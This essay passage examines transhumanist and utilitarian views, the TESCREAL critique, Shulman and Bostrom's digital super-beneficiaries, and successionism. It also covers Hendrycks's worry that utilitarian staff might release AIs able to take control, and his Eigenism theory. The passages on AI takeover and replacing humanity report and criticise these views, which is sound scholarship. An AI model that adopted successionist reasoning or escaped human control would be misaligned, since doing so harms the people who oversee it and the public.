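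The forecasts for cryonics are also hard to interpret because people who give revival a low chance may still think the technology can work. One reader was almost certain that cryonics works in principle, but put the chance of revival at about 3%, partly because a global catastrophe might come first. He wondered whether that made him a nonbeliever.

Signing up for cryonics is a better sign of commitment, and about 4% of participants had done so in each survey from 2011 to 2014. In 2011, 54% were considering it and 36% rejected it. In 2012, only 23% said they did not want it, but the organisers had added answers for people who were procrastinating and people who could not get it where they lived. A quarter chose one of these, so the fall in rejections may not mean anyone had changed their mind.

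Gwern notes in *LessWrong and cryonics* that, in the 2012 answers, the site's veterans thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, even though about a sixth of the veterans and none of the newcomers had signed up. Veterans may have had more money, or they may have been more willing to pay for a small chance of a very long life. If the site led people to sign up, it apparently didn't do so by making them more optimistic.

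Very few participants gave money to fight ageing. In 2012 they reported giving an average of $13 a year to charities working on it, compared with $309 to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation teaching reasoning skills. At least three-quarters gave nothing to either cause, so a few large donors must account for both averages. The difference could be because some participants thought a superintelligence would be the quickest cure for ageing, as Yudkowsky did at 20, or because some cared more about preventing human extinction.

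Interest in cryonics was lower among readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. In the *acx 2021 survey*, about 45% of respondents had not signed up and did not intend to. Interest among ordinary readers was probably lower still, because people who care about cryonics are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

### Effective altruists, philosophers and the public

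Surveys of effective altruists come closer to measuring utilitarianism itself. In 2019 the research group Rethink Priorities offered utilitarianism as a separate answer, and about 70% of respondents chose it, while about 10% chose another kind of consequentialism. Effective altruists and rationalists only partly overlap, and in 2014 only 28% of LessWrong participants called themselves effective altruists.

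Professional philosophers are much less likely than LessWrong users to be consequentialists. In a 2009 survey of 931 people, mainly philosophy professors and graduate students, 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 26% towards deontology and 18% towards virtue ethics. In the 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, roughly half the share on LessWrong. Respondents in 2020 could accept more than one theory.

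In the 2020 survey, about 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality, a choice many critics of transhumanism consider foolish, and 41% said they would not. These answers don't show how many philosophers think society should urgently try to end ageing, or how many of those who refused immortality would still want another five hundred years.

The American public was more reluctant. In 2013 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 2,000 adults on medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. De Grey might suspect that some of those who declined were imagining extra decades of frailty.

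Most of Pew's results are compatible with wanting death to be voluntary, since anti-deathists would not force anyone to have the treatments. But 51% of respondents thought the treatments would be bad for society. People who think so may want to stop others from having them, which conflicts with anti-deathism.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people think about extinction, using a version of Parfit's comparison between a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference in loss between the second and third outcomes was much greater than between the first and second. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the basic version agreed with him.

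Many people changed their answers when the researchers changed the details of the scenario. Nearly half agreed with Parfit if the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. About three-quarters agreed if they learned that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. Most people probably think first about those who die, and consider the lives that will never happen only when prompted. Their first reaction is closer to that of de Grey, who said "so what?" to the loss of future generations, than to Bostrom's.

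Few people outside these movements therefore share the whole set of views. Several critics have argued something like the claim that a small and unusual group has imposed its philosophy on the development of AI.

### Gebru, Torres and other critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with their technology and spread through the universe. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap so much that people should think of them as one, and that they grew out of twentieth-century eugenics.

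Gebru and Torres think the bundle explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly any intellectual task. They consider AGI inherently unsafe because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a single-purpose system against its purpose. They believe people pursue AGI anyway because they expect it to bring utopia, and they say this both of enthusiasts who want AI as fast as possible and of people who fear it will kill everyone. In their view, both groups draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination against minorities and damage to the environment.

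Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes a similar argument about strategy, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". By her account, transhumanists found that their libertarian politics and boundless optimism put people off. In 2002 Hughes advised them to stress safety and fairness instead. They then presented their old aims as humanitarian work, first as a way to save lives and later as a way to prevent human extinction. As evidence that the aims stayed the same, she compares the Extropians' list of goals with the projects that Bankman-Fried's charitable fund wanted to support.

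Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, emphasizes death more. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that technology billionaires and the thinkers they fund believe in salvation through technology. He thinks the belief appeals to them because it turns every problem into a technical one, promises endless growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including mortality.

The critics combine three claims that need different evidence. Looking at who founded and paid for these movements is enough to show that the same people built them. It takes more evidence to show that the movements share a doctrine, and still more to show that the doctrine is why companies are building AGI.

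### The same people and institutions

The critics are largely right that these movements had people in common. Yudkowsky and Hanson were active among the Extropians before they shared a blog, and Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association before longtermists took up his calculations about the future. The investor Peter Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute and to de Grey's research on ageing, and was an early backer of DeepMind.

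Cosmism fits this history least well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. The movement is real, since Goertzel wrote a cosmist manifesto, but it influenced LessWrong much less than Extropianism did.

The claim about eugenics is harder to assess. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society, and transhumanists want people to be able to improve their genes. But Ettinger and Harrington did not need eugenics to argue against death, and More rejected the coercion that made early twentieth-century eugenics so cruel. Several founders of modern statistics were also eugenicists, but people don't usually treat that as evidence of what statisticians believe now.

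Gebru and Torres could reply that enhancement can be harmful even if nobody is forced into it. If most parents who can afford it choose taller children with higher IQs, society may come to value short or disabled people less. That is a serious objection to genetic enhancement, but it has little to do with whether a 90-year-old should be able to go on living.

### How much doctrine they share

Gleiberman quotes texts that combine opposition to death with utilitarian arithmetic. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and claimed that the Singularity would bring the most good to the most people for a given amount of money. In 2006 de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work, since ageing kills over 100,000 people a day. When asked whether feeding the hungry was more urgent, he compared the healthy years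 that each policy would add.

These are good examples of a utilitarian case against death, and they show that others in this circle compared charities by lives saved per dollar before effective altruists did. But the people Gleiberman describes disagreed about what to maximise. De Grey cared about people dying now and was unmoved by the loss of future generations. Bostrom's calculation gives future generations almost all the weight. Pearce put the abolition of suffering first, and More did not believe in maximising total wellbeing.

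The LessWrong surveys give some support to the idea of a shared outlook. In 2014, respondents who thought it likelier that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000 also tended to think cryonics likelier to work (a correlation of 0.48) and to think better of the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Singularity Institute's new name (0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that answers about lifespan shared 23% of their variation with answers about cryonics and less than 10% with opinions of the institute's mission, so people who agreed on one of these questions often disagreed on the others.

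The organisers were puzzled that people with these beliefs seemed less worried about global catastrophe, but they appear to have misread their data. The question was about the chance of reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of humanity, so the negative correlation means that supporters of the institute were slightly more worried than other participants.

Even on LessWrong, only 16% of participants in the 2014 survey thought unfriendly AI was the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity, while 21% chose an engineered pandemic. Libertarianism, which had united the early Extropians, fell from 37% of all participants in 2009 to 25% in 2014. New arrivals probably explain much of this change, because the number of participants grew about ninefold over the period and newcomers were less libertarian than members who had followed Yudkowsky and Hanson since the Overcoming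 Bias days.

Defenders of the movements emphasize these differences. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a monolith, and that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Hughes, whose advice Gleiberman uses as evidence of a common strategy, wrote with Eli Sennesh that TESCREAL is a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies that contradict each other. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan reported that effective altruists who mostly want to help the poor were astounded to be described as part of a eugenics plot.

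Gebru and Torres can accept most of this and still group the movements together. Catholics and Protestants disagree bitterly, but they have enough in common for historians to write about Christianity. The movements in the bundle also share some assumptions, such as that technology could change human life beyond recognition and that the future could be enormous. But these assumptions are much weaker than a doctrine, since someone can believe both and still think that death at 90 is fine, that the number of people affected doesn't matter, or that nobody should build AGI.

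### Did the doctrine lead to the race for AGI?

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky had some influence on AI development. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Although he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to stop AGI, Altman was in a position to know.

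This does not show that companies would have ignored AGI otherwise. At a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, three decades before More and Morrow started *Extropy*, the field's founders already hoped to make machines simulate every aspect of intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which does not address Lazar's point about history.

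Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. Once AI systems could write software and answer customers' questions, companies had reason to want better ones whether or not they believed in the Singularity. Transhumanist ideas probably had the most influence around 2010, when AGI seemed an eccentric goal and a few believers could decide whether a laboratory got started. They explain much less of the later investment by large technology companies.

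The doctrine also leads people to opposite AI policies. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, and compared this to murder. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 that building a superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. Both arguments assume that death is bad, and the three men disagree mainly about what AI will do.

Gleiberman thinks transhumanists took up the language of safety to protect their project, because people who admit that a technology is dangerous seem more trustworthy when they ask to build it. This may well be true of some companies, but it does not fit the early record. The Transhumanist Declaration warned in 1998 that technology might drive intelligent life to extinction, and Yudkowsky doubted in April 2001 that a superintelligence would be kind, both before Hughes gave his advice in 2002. Yudkowsky also abandoned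 the kind of AI he had wanted to build, which he would hardly have done if he had adopted caution only to win support.

Gleiberman also finds it somewhat paradoxical that the same people warn about technologies and count failing to develop them as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk resolves the paradox because it covers permanent stagnation as well as extinction. Someone can hold both views, just as a person can want a new medicine and want it tested first. One may still object that Bostrom's idea of human potential is peculiar, or that the public never agreed to pursue it.

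### Becker and the wish to escape death

Becker's claim about motives fits some people well. The young Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence partly to save his grandparents, and Ngo said his own wish to avoid death came mostly from fear. Thiel and other wealthy investors have paid for research on ageing.

It fits others badly. Bostrom's argument for safety would be just as strong if he expected to die at 80 without benefiting, because nearly all the value it is based on belongs to people who do not yet exist. Someone whose main aim was to escape death would have more reason to choose speed, as Bostrom showed when he considered only existing people. The surveys do not suggest that most LessWrong readers were desperate to survive. About 96% had not signed up for cryonics, and most gave no money to research on ageing. Cryonics is an imperfect test, since many people expect it to fail, but people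 terrified of death might be expected to sign up at a higher rate.

Even where Becker is right about motives, he has not shown that the beliefs are false. A man who is afraid of dying in a fire may still be right that his house has faulty wiring. Such motives are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, because people easily believe that something they badly want is possible.

*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026) is one of the longest replies to Becker. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade who has worked with Bostrom on catastrophic risks. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by claiming that superintelligence is impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. He sees the same contradiction in Becker's view that people will never settle space but will waste resources trying.

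Neither is really a contradiction. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, but a government could reasonably stop a company from spending the nation's savings on one. Companies trying to build a superintelligence could also do a lot of damage with the systems they build along the way. Becker would contradict himself only if he said the regulation was needed to prevent harm from a superintelligence itself.

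Ćirković's reply to Becker is stronger on space. Becker argued that if an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs were about to hit Earth, staying here would be safer than moving to a Mars base of the kind Elon Musk wants, because everyone on Earth would probably die but everyone on Mars certainly would without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that the first settlements will certainly depend on Earth, but that later ones need not, and that they will become independent sooner if people start sooner. Becker is right about a small base in the near future, but Ćirković is describing a much larger settlement that may take centuries. It is still uncertain whether such a settlement is possible, so neither can resolve the disagreement by argument.

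Becker also holds that humanity's greatest problems are social, so more technology will not solve them. Ćirković replies that social solutions are technological too, using the novelist Ursula Le Guin's broad definition of technology as all active human dealings with the material world. This changes the meaning of the word without answering Becker. If a country has enough food but its government lets people starve, a better harvest will not save them. They need political reform, whether or not it is called technology.

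The same essay is a reply to the critic Adam Kirsch, who thought transhumanists, like the environmental thinkers who would welcome human extinction, looked forward to a world without humans. Ćirković objects that transhumanists want people to become something better while keeping human values and knowledge, and that this is very different from wanting them to vanish. Anti-deathists should agree, provided the people alive today survive the change.

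Ćirković's own views are good evidence that transhumanists don't share a single doctrine. He defends the study of existential risk as the foundation of all serious thought about the future, but he dismisses the idea that advanced AI will exterminate humanity as "unsupported nonsense", citing Yudkowsky and Soares as an example. He also defines transhumanism so broadly that it includes anyone who thinks knowledge can improve the human condition, which would cover most doctors and perhaps Becker.

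Ćirković spends much of the essay attacking Becker's politics and motives. Becker had written of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", and Ćirković retorts that a billionaire's foundation paid for Becker's book. If funding discredits an argument, it discredits both men's arguments. Ćirković does not address the charge that transhumanists are driven by a wish to escape death. An anti-deathist could simply admit the wish and ask what is wrong with it. Becker would then have to explain why wanting to live is a worse reason for research on ageing than for research on cancer, although he could still say that it is a poor reason to believe that a superintelligence will soon make us immortal.

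## Whether utilitarians should accept replacement by AIs, 2012 to 2026

Kirsch's charge that transhumanists look forward to a world without humans is unfair to anti-deathists, but it is harder for total utilitarians to dismiss. If AIs can have wellbeing, they may get more of it than people do from the same resources, and they may eventually far outnumber people. A theory that ranks outcomes only by total wellbeing would then favour giving the resources to the AIs, even if people died as a result.

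Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could instead run ten digital minds for a year. The choice is between one month of life and 120 months. If all the months are equally good, a total utilitarian should run the digital minds. She is assuming that they are conscious, that their lives are worth living, and that new lives can make up for the one that ends.

Utilitarians were discussing such trade-offs long before chatbots became popular. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked on his blog whether pleasure and pain would take the same energy to produce in engineered minds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered turning almost the entire accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He was inclined to set aside the Milky Way for people, which would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium.

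### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the underlying problem in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give the monster everything, including their lives, which Nozick found unacceptable. Parfit thought it was hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, has the same effect.

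In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could make utility monsters real. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". They considered "utility monster" pejorative, though they had used it in an earlier draft. A super-beneficiary differs from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more than a human's because of its higher moral status. They list nine ways digital minds could exceed humans.

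| Advantage | How it might arise | Theories of wellbeing on which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Software copies itself as fast as hardware allows | Nearly all |
| Cost of living | Digital minds need no food or housing | Nearly all |
| Speed | A mind lives through thousands of years in one calendar year | Nearly all |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | Designers leave out boredom and most suffering | Pleasure |
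| Intensity of pleasure | Designers create bliss that no human brain can feel | Pleasure |
| Easy preferences | A mind wants only that at least fourteen stars exist | Satisfied preferences |
| Strong preferences | A mind wants things far more strongly than people can | Satisfied preferences |
| Other goods | A mind has superhuman knowledge, achievements or friendships | Several distinct goods |
| Size | Much larger or smaller minds yield more wellbeing for their cost | Nearly all |

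Their argument about intensity starts from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating can add nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer would have no reason to copy this imbalance and could try to make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Nobody knows whether pleasures can be that intense, but the other advantages don't depend on it.

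The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument conflates two kinds of claim. Nozick's utility monster is a single being that gains more than anyone else. A million digital minds that each gain as much as one person would are not utility monsters, because they outweigh the person only when their gains are added up. A reader who refused to add up the harms of dust specks to outweigh torture might also refuse to add up these gains, though each digital mind has as much at stake as the person. Refusing to add up gains wouldn't help against a single utility monster.

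### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian view would require people to hand over all their resources and "let humanity perish" once it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this.

They also think the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income because AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds have an equal right to the payment and can copy themselves, there will soon be so many claimants that each payment falls below what a human needs to live. Equal voting rights would let the copies outvote everyone else. A government could prevent this by restricting copying or by favouring humans, but most people would object to similar treatment of a human minority.

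Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all the world's future resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think the split may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the future could be so rich.

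If the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, as Bostrom had earlier estimated, a 0.01% share would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. But if the economy stayed at its present size, the same share would leave people with a ten-thousandth of what they have now, and nearly all of them would starve. Total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold for that share to keep today's population at its present standard of living.

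A utilitarian with no special concern for humans might still prefer the third division, which leaves humans 0.01% of the resources. If the AIs' supporters demanded everything, people would have good reason to fight them. Demanding the last 0.01% would be a mistake if it raised the chance of losing the whole future by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend making both extremes less likely and compromise more likely. They also want people to avoid creating minds that suffer terribly, even if this requires some sacrifice from humans. They admit a compromise would be hard to maintain once humans were outnumbered and much less capable. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They leave open whether it is objectionable to design someone to consent, and they don't claim the compromise is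 ideal according to the correct moral theory.

### Why anti-deathists resist replacement

Anti-deathists object first to the deaths that replacement would cause. If AIs replaced eight billion people against their will, each person would lose the rest of their life, and on Nagel's account no number of happy newcomers would reduce that person's loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the person-affecting view by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, people need not create super-beneficiaries, and must not do so if the new beings would harm those already alive. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have moral reason to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than their own.

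However, anti-deathism protects individuals, not the human species. Suppose everyone now alive lived in good health for as long as they wished but had no more children, and AIs inherited the world when the last person chose to die. Nobody would have died involuntarily, so an anti-deathist would need some other reason to object. People might also become digital minds and share the advantages in the table. For example, an existing person whose mind ran faster would have more years of experience. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to someone's mind might destroy their identity, in which case the upgrade would be another kind of death.

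Once digital minds exist, anti-deathism may not favour humans over them. If an AI is conscious and wants to go on living, deleting it is also an involuntary death. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such deletions common, because a company could erase an obsolete mind and run a newer one on the same hardware. A total utilitarian could accept this turnover if each year of life were equally good whichever mind lived it, but an anti-deathist would count each deletion as a harm. If there were only enough energy to keep either one person or ten existing digital minds alive, the badness of death would be no reason to choose the person. Anti-deathists who want to protect people therefore have good reason to limit how many digital minds anyone creates, to prevent such a shortage.

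### Successors chosen for their intelligence

Successionism is the view that AIs replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Many of its best-known supporters do not base it on wellbeing. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through reward, said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist". According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity.

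Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a technology movement whose members want to speed up AI development. Guillaume Verdon, one of its leaders, wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and thinks that keeping to the human form hinders this. His goal can conflict sharply with utilitarianism. If brilliant but unconscious machines filled the galaxy, Verdon's goal would be met, but a utilitarian would consider the galaxy worthless and might prefer trillions of contented minds no cleverer than a dog's.

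Sutton also said that human extinction would be acceptable if people were really preventing the universe from being the best it could be. A utilitarian could agree only if "best" meant having the most wellbeing.

The appeal to evolution is a poor argument for either group. AIs might outcompete humans by being more ruthless, but that would not make their victory good. Sutton has also called succession inevitable, but people reasonably try to postpone many things they can't avoid forever. Anti-deathists have heard the same defence of ageing, and Marsh's reply in his cryonics glossary, "That makes it good?", also applies here.

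### Are utilitarians at AI companies a danger?

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued that utilitarians are a greater danger than accelerationists. He wrote that utilitarians have more influence at AI companies and that their concern for wellbeing makes their views sound kind. He accepted that perhaps none of the influential employees he had in mind would endorse human extinction, but he feared that they might face a choice between protecting people and creating an enormous number of happy AIs.

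For example, the public might vote to keep humans in control of every part of society. Utilitarians at a company might think this would deprive future AIs of a vast amount of wellbeing, and so release AIs that could take control. Hendrycks is right that strict total utilitarianism can favour releasing them. Eight billion humans are less than a billionth of a billionth of the 10³⁸ simulated people in Bostrom's estimate. A total utilitarian who was sure the AIs would flourish should accept human extinction for even a very small increase in the AIs' chance of existing.

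His evidence that people in the industry would act this way is much weaker. He relies partly on two estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley:

- About 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us.
- About 5% think AI will be fitter for survival, so humans should accept going extinct as nearly all species do.

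Hendrycks treats the first group as utilitarians and the second as accelerationists. But someone can think AIs will be morally superior because they will be more honest or less cruel, without believing that only total wellbeing matters. So the 10% may include many people who aren't utilitarians. Hendrycks also cites the figure to support a claim about the leaders of AI companies, although Critch was estimating the views of AI professionals in general. AI Frontiers gives no sample or method for either number, so both are best read as one well-placed person's impression.

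Some successionists almost certainly work in the AI industry. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian politicians that some people want AI to replace humanity as the natural next step in evolution, and that there were many public comments to that effect, according to openparliament.ca. Their number is much less certain. Hendrycks suspects that accelerationists keep quiet to protect their jobs. He mentions Michael Druggan, who expressed such views and shortly afterward announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of his posts about AI.

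Hendrycks also quotes utilitarians and people close to them. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. This is direct evidence that at least one utilitarian would give up human control, but not that he wants humans to die. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

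Bostrom's former institute sometimes separated "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. Hendrycks thinks the distinction played down human extinction. It does allow someone to say that human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if happy AIs survived. But people who want to prevent human extinction also need a term for it, so using the distinction is not evidence of indifference.

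Many people who shape AI values at the leading companies have roots in effective altruism. Hendrycks names Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and now works at Anthropic. Most effective altruists who answered the 2019 survey chose utilitarianism, but the organisers did not ask whether AIs should replace humans. Effective altruists have also spent a great deal of money trying to prevent human extinction.

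Hendrycks suggests that the US government should eventually block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" within AI companies. A rule aimed at beliefs would be hard to apply, since people can hide what they think and many utilitarians oppose replacement. Rules against releasing AIs that can escape human control would also stop accelerationists and careless companies.

Hendrycks has competing interests. His AI Frontiers author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists him as the publication's editor-in-chief and as the director of the Center for AI Safety, which funds it. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), in April 2025 he was advising Elon Musk's company xAI for a symbolic $1 salary and held no equity. xAI competes with Anthropic, which he says has the strongest concentration of utilitarians. He also recommends a moral theory called Eigenism without mentioning in the essay that he devised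 it.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that a person should care about others in proportion to how much of that person's identity they carry. By identity he means a pattern of memories, values, relationships and projects, some of which exists in other people. The person should maximise

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

where w is the wellbeing of each human, animal or AI, and c is its connectedness to the person. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks wants something in between.

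In the version he develops most fully, beings that carry the same information share the credit for it. If only a woman and her husband remember their honeymoon, each gets half the credit for that memory. If a billion people speak her language, each gets a billionth of the credit for the language. Intimate relationships therefore count for much more than traits she shares with strangers.

A community also has a pattern, made up of its laws, history and relationships, and Hendrycks thinks public officials should protect it. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI whose pleasure is thousands of times more intense than any human's. A utilitarian mayor might have to sell, but an Eigenist mayor should refuse because the AI has no connection with the city.

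Hendrycks gives a mathematical argument against enlarging a happy community with a vast number of barely happy strangers. If N people have wellbeing w_old, and M newcomers with wellbeing w_new share only a generic fraction g of the community's pattern, the change in value is about

(M ÷ (N + M)) × g × (w_new − w_old).

The change is never larger than g × (w_new − w_old), however many newcomers arrive. It is negative if the newcomers are less happy than the people already there, so Eigenism avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion in this case.

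But super-beneficiaries would be happier than existing people, so the change is positive. With enough wellbeing, they could even justify replacing everyone. Suppose each person has 10 units of wellbeing and together they carry the community's whole pattern, for a value of 1 × 10 = 10. If AIs that carry a tenth of the pattern replace them, the value is 0.1 × w_new, which is greater than 10 whenever each AI has more than 100 units. The mayor's supercomputer, with pleasure thousands of times more intense than ours, could easily exceed that threshold.

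Hendrycks could answer that such an AI would share far less than a tenth of the community's pattern. That would raise the threshold for replacement but not remove it, and AIs trained on human writing may share quite a lot of the pattern. He also sketches an optional version of his theory in which losing an irreplaceable person can be infinitely bad. This version would block the replacement, but he thinks the theory probably works without it.

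His estimates for an individual are awkward in a different way. These are some of the weights he gives for a typical person.

| Being | Weight |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| A close AI companion, if it is sentient | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| All 8.1 billion strangers together | 0.0071 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |

A unit of wellbeing for the AI companion counts about ten times as much as a unit for every stranger on Earth. This is odd for a theory that Hendrycks recommends as a way to protect humanity. One commenter on the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* pointed out that the dog has roughly three-quarters the weight of all foreign strangers combined, and called this repugnant. Another worry in the discussion was that Eigenism might justify racism or sexism. Hendrycks says race gives people only negligible reasons for concern, but in his estimates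 a stranger from a person's own culture still counts about twelve times as much as a foreign one.

He describes the figures as illustrative, and argues that people have further reasons not to harm strangers because cruelty undermines cooperation. He also thinks policies that greatly help millions of strangers can be worth some personal inconvenience. Those reasons make Eigenism more humane in practice, but a stranger's death still has almost no weight in itself.

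Eigenism supports much of what anti-deathists want. Hendrycks favours longevity research and hopes future communities will reconstruct the dead from their records. But he measures the harm of death by how much connected wellbeing is lost, so a person who leaves descendants loses less by dying. An anti-deathist could reply that even if her children carry on her values, she will not experience their lives.

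### What utilitarians can reply

Some commenters on the forum post thought Hendrycks had assumed that impartiality must be wrong because people dislike its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked them too, which is a fair reason to distrust a privileged group's judgement of its own privileges. But slave owners who gave up their slaves lost only what they had no right to, whereas people killed to make room for AIs would lose their lives.

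Another reply is that utilitarians have no reason to welcome just any AI. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might fill the universe with things that have no wellbeing, or with minds that suffer. Someone who wants happy successors therefore has to solve the same safety problem as someone who wants to protect humans. One commenter objected that a badly designed AI might kill everyone and still pursue its own wellbeing very effectively, which is possible, but a utilitarian would be foolish to count on it.

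We also don't know whether AIs can be conscious. A total utilitarian could still favor replacement despite this doubt, because a 10% chance of 10³⁸ happy minds outweighs eight billion certain lives. But the doubt gives her a strong reason to wait and learn more. Bostrom's argument that a little safety is worth a long delay applies here too, provided the delay itself is reasonably safe. Humans can still create successors later, but they can't correct a mistake once they are extinct. Utilitarians who share Yudkowsky's view that a good life involves more than pleasure have even more reason to wait, because they have more to get right.

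Moral uncertainty also favours the compromise, although the result depends on how one handles it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in total utilitarianism and 10% confident in a view that protects existing people, and each view scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Total utilitarianism gives the compromise 0.9999, and the other view gives it 0.9. Weighted by confidence, giving everything to AIs scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while the compromise scores 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.99.

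The answer changes if the decision-maker counts lives instead of scores. If all the resources could support 10³⁸ digital people, 0.01% of them could support 10³⁴, so she will give humans nothing unless she is almost certain that total utilitarianism is false. Shulman and Bostrom consider both ways of handling the uncertainty and find it more plausible to reserve something for humans, which prevents the theory with the largest numbers from deciding everything.

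If humans and AIs can both flourish, the most reassuring reply is that sparing humanity would take few resources, but this is less reassuring if protecting humans puts the AIs' future at risk. If guaranteeing human survival lowered the chance of a flourishing AI civilisation by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about a hundred times the loss from giving humans the 0.01% share. A strict total utilitarian could therefore offer humans a billion stars and still refuse to guarantee their survival. To guarantee it, she would need a reason other than total wellbeing, such as a duty not to kill people who want to live.

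## Whether deaths during delay justify building superintelligence sooner, 2014 to 2026

A duty towards people who want to live is a reason not to replace them with AIs, but it can also be a reason to build superintelligence quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that people who count only those now alive have more reason to rush dangerous technologies, because otherwise almost all of them will be dead within a century. He did not work out how much danger they should accept, but he tried to calculate it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). There he set aside future generations, whose numbers had dominated "Astronomical Waste", and concluded that existing people would often gain from accepting even a high risk of extinction.

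### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones had already considered how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, and the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers the death rate.

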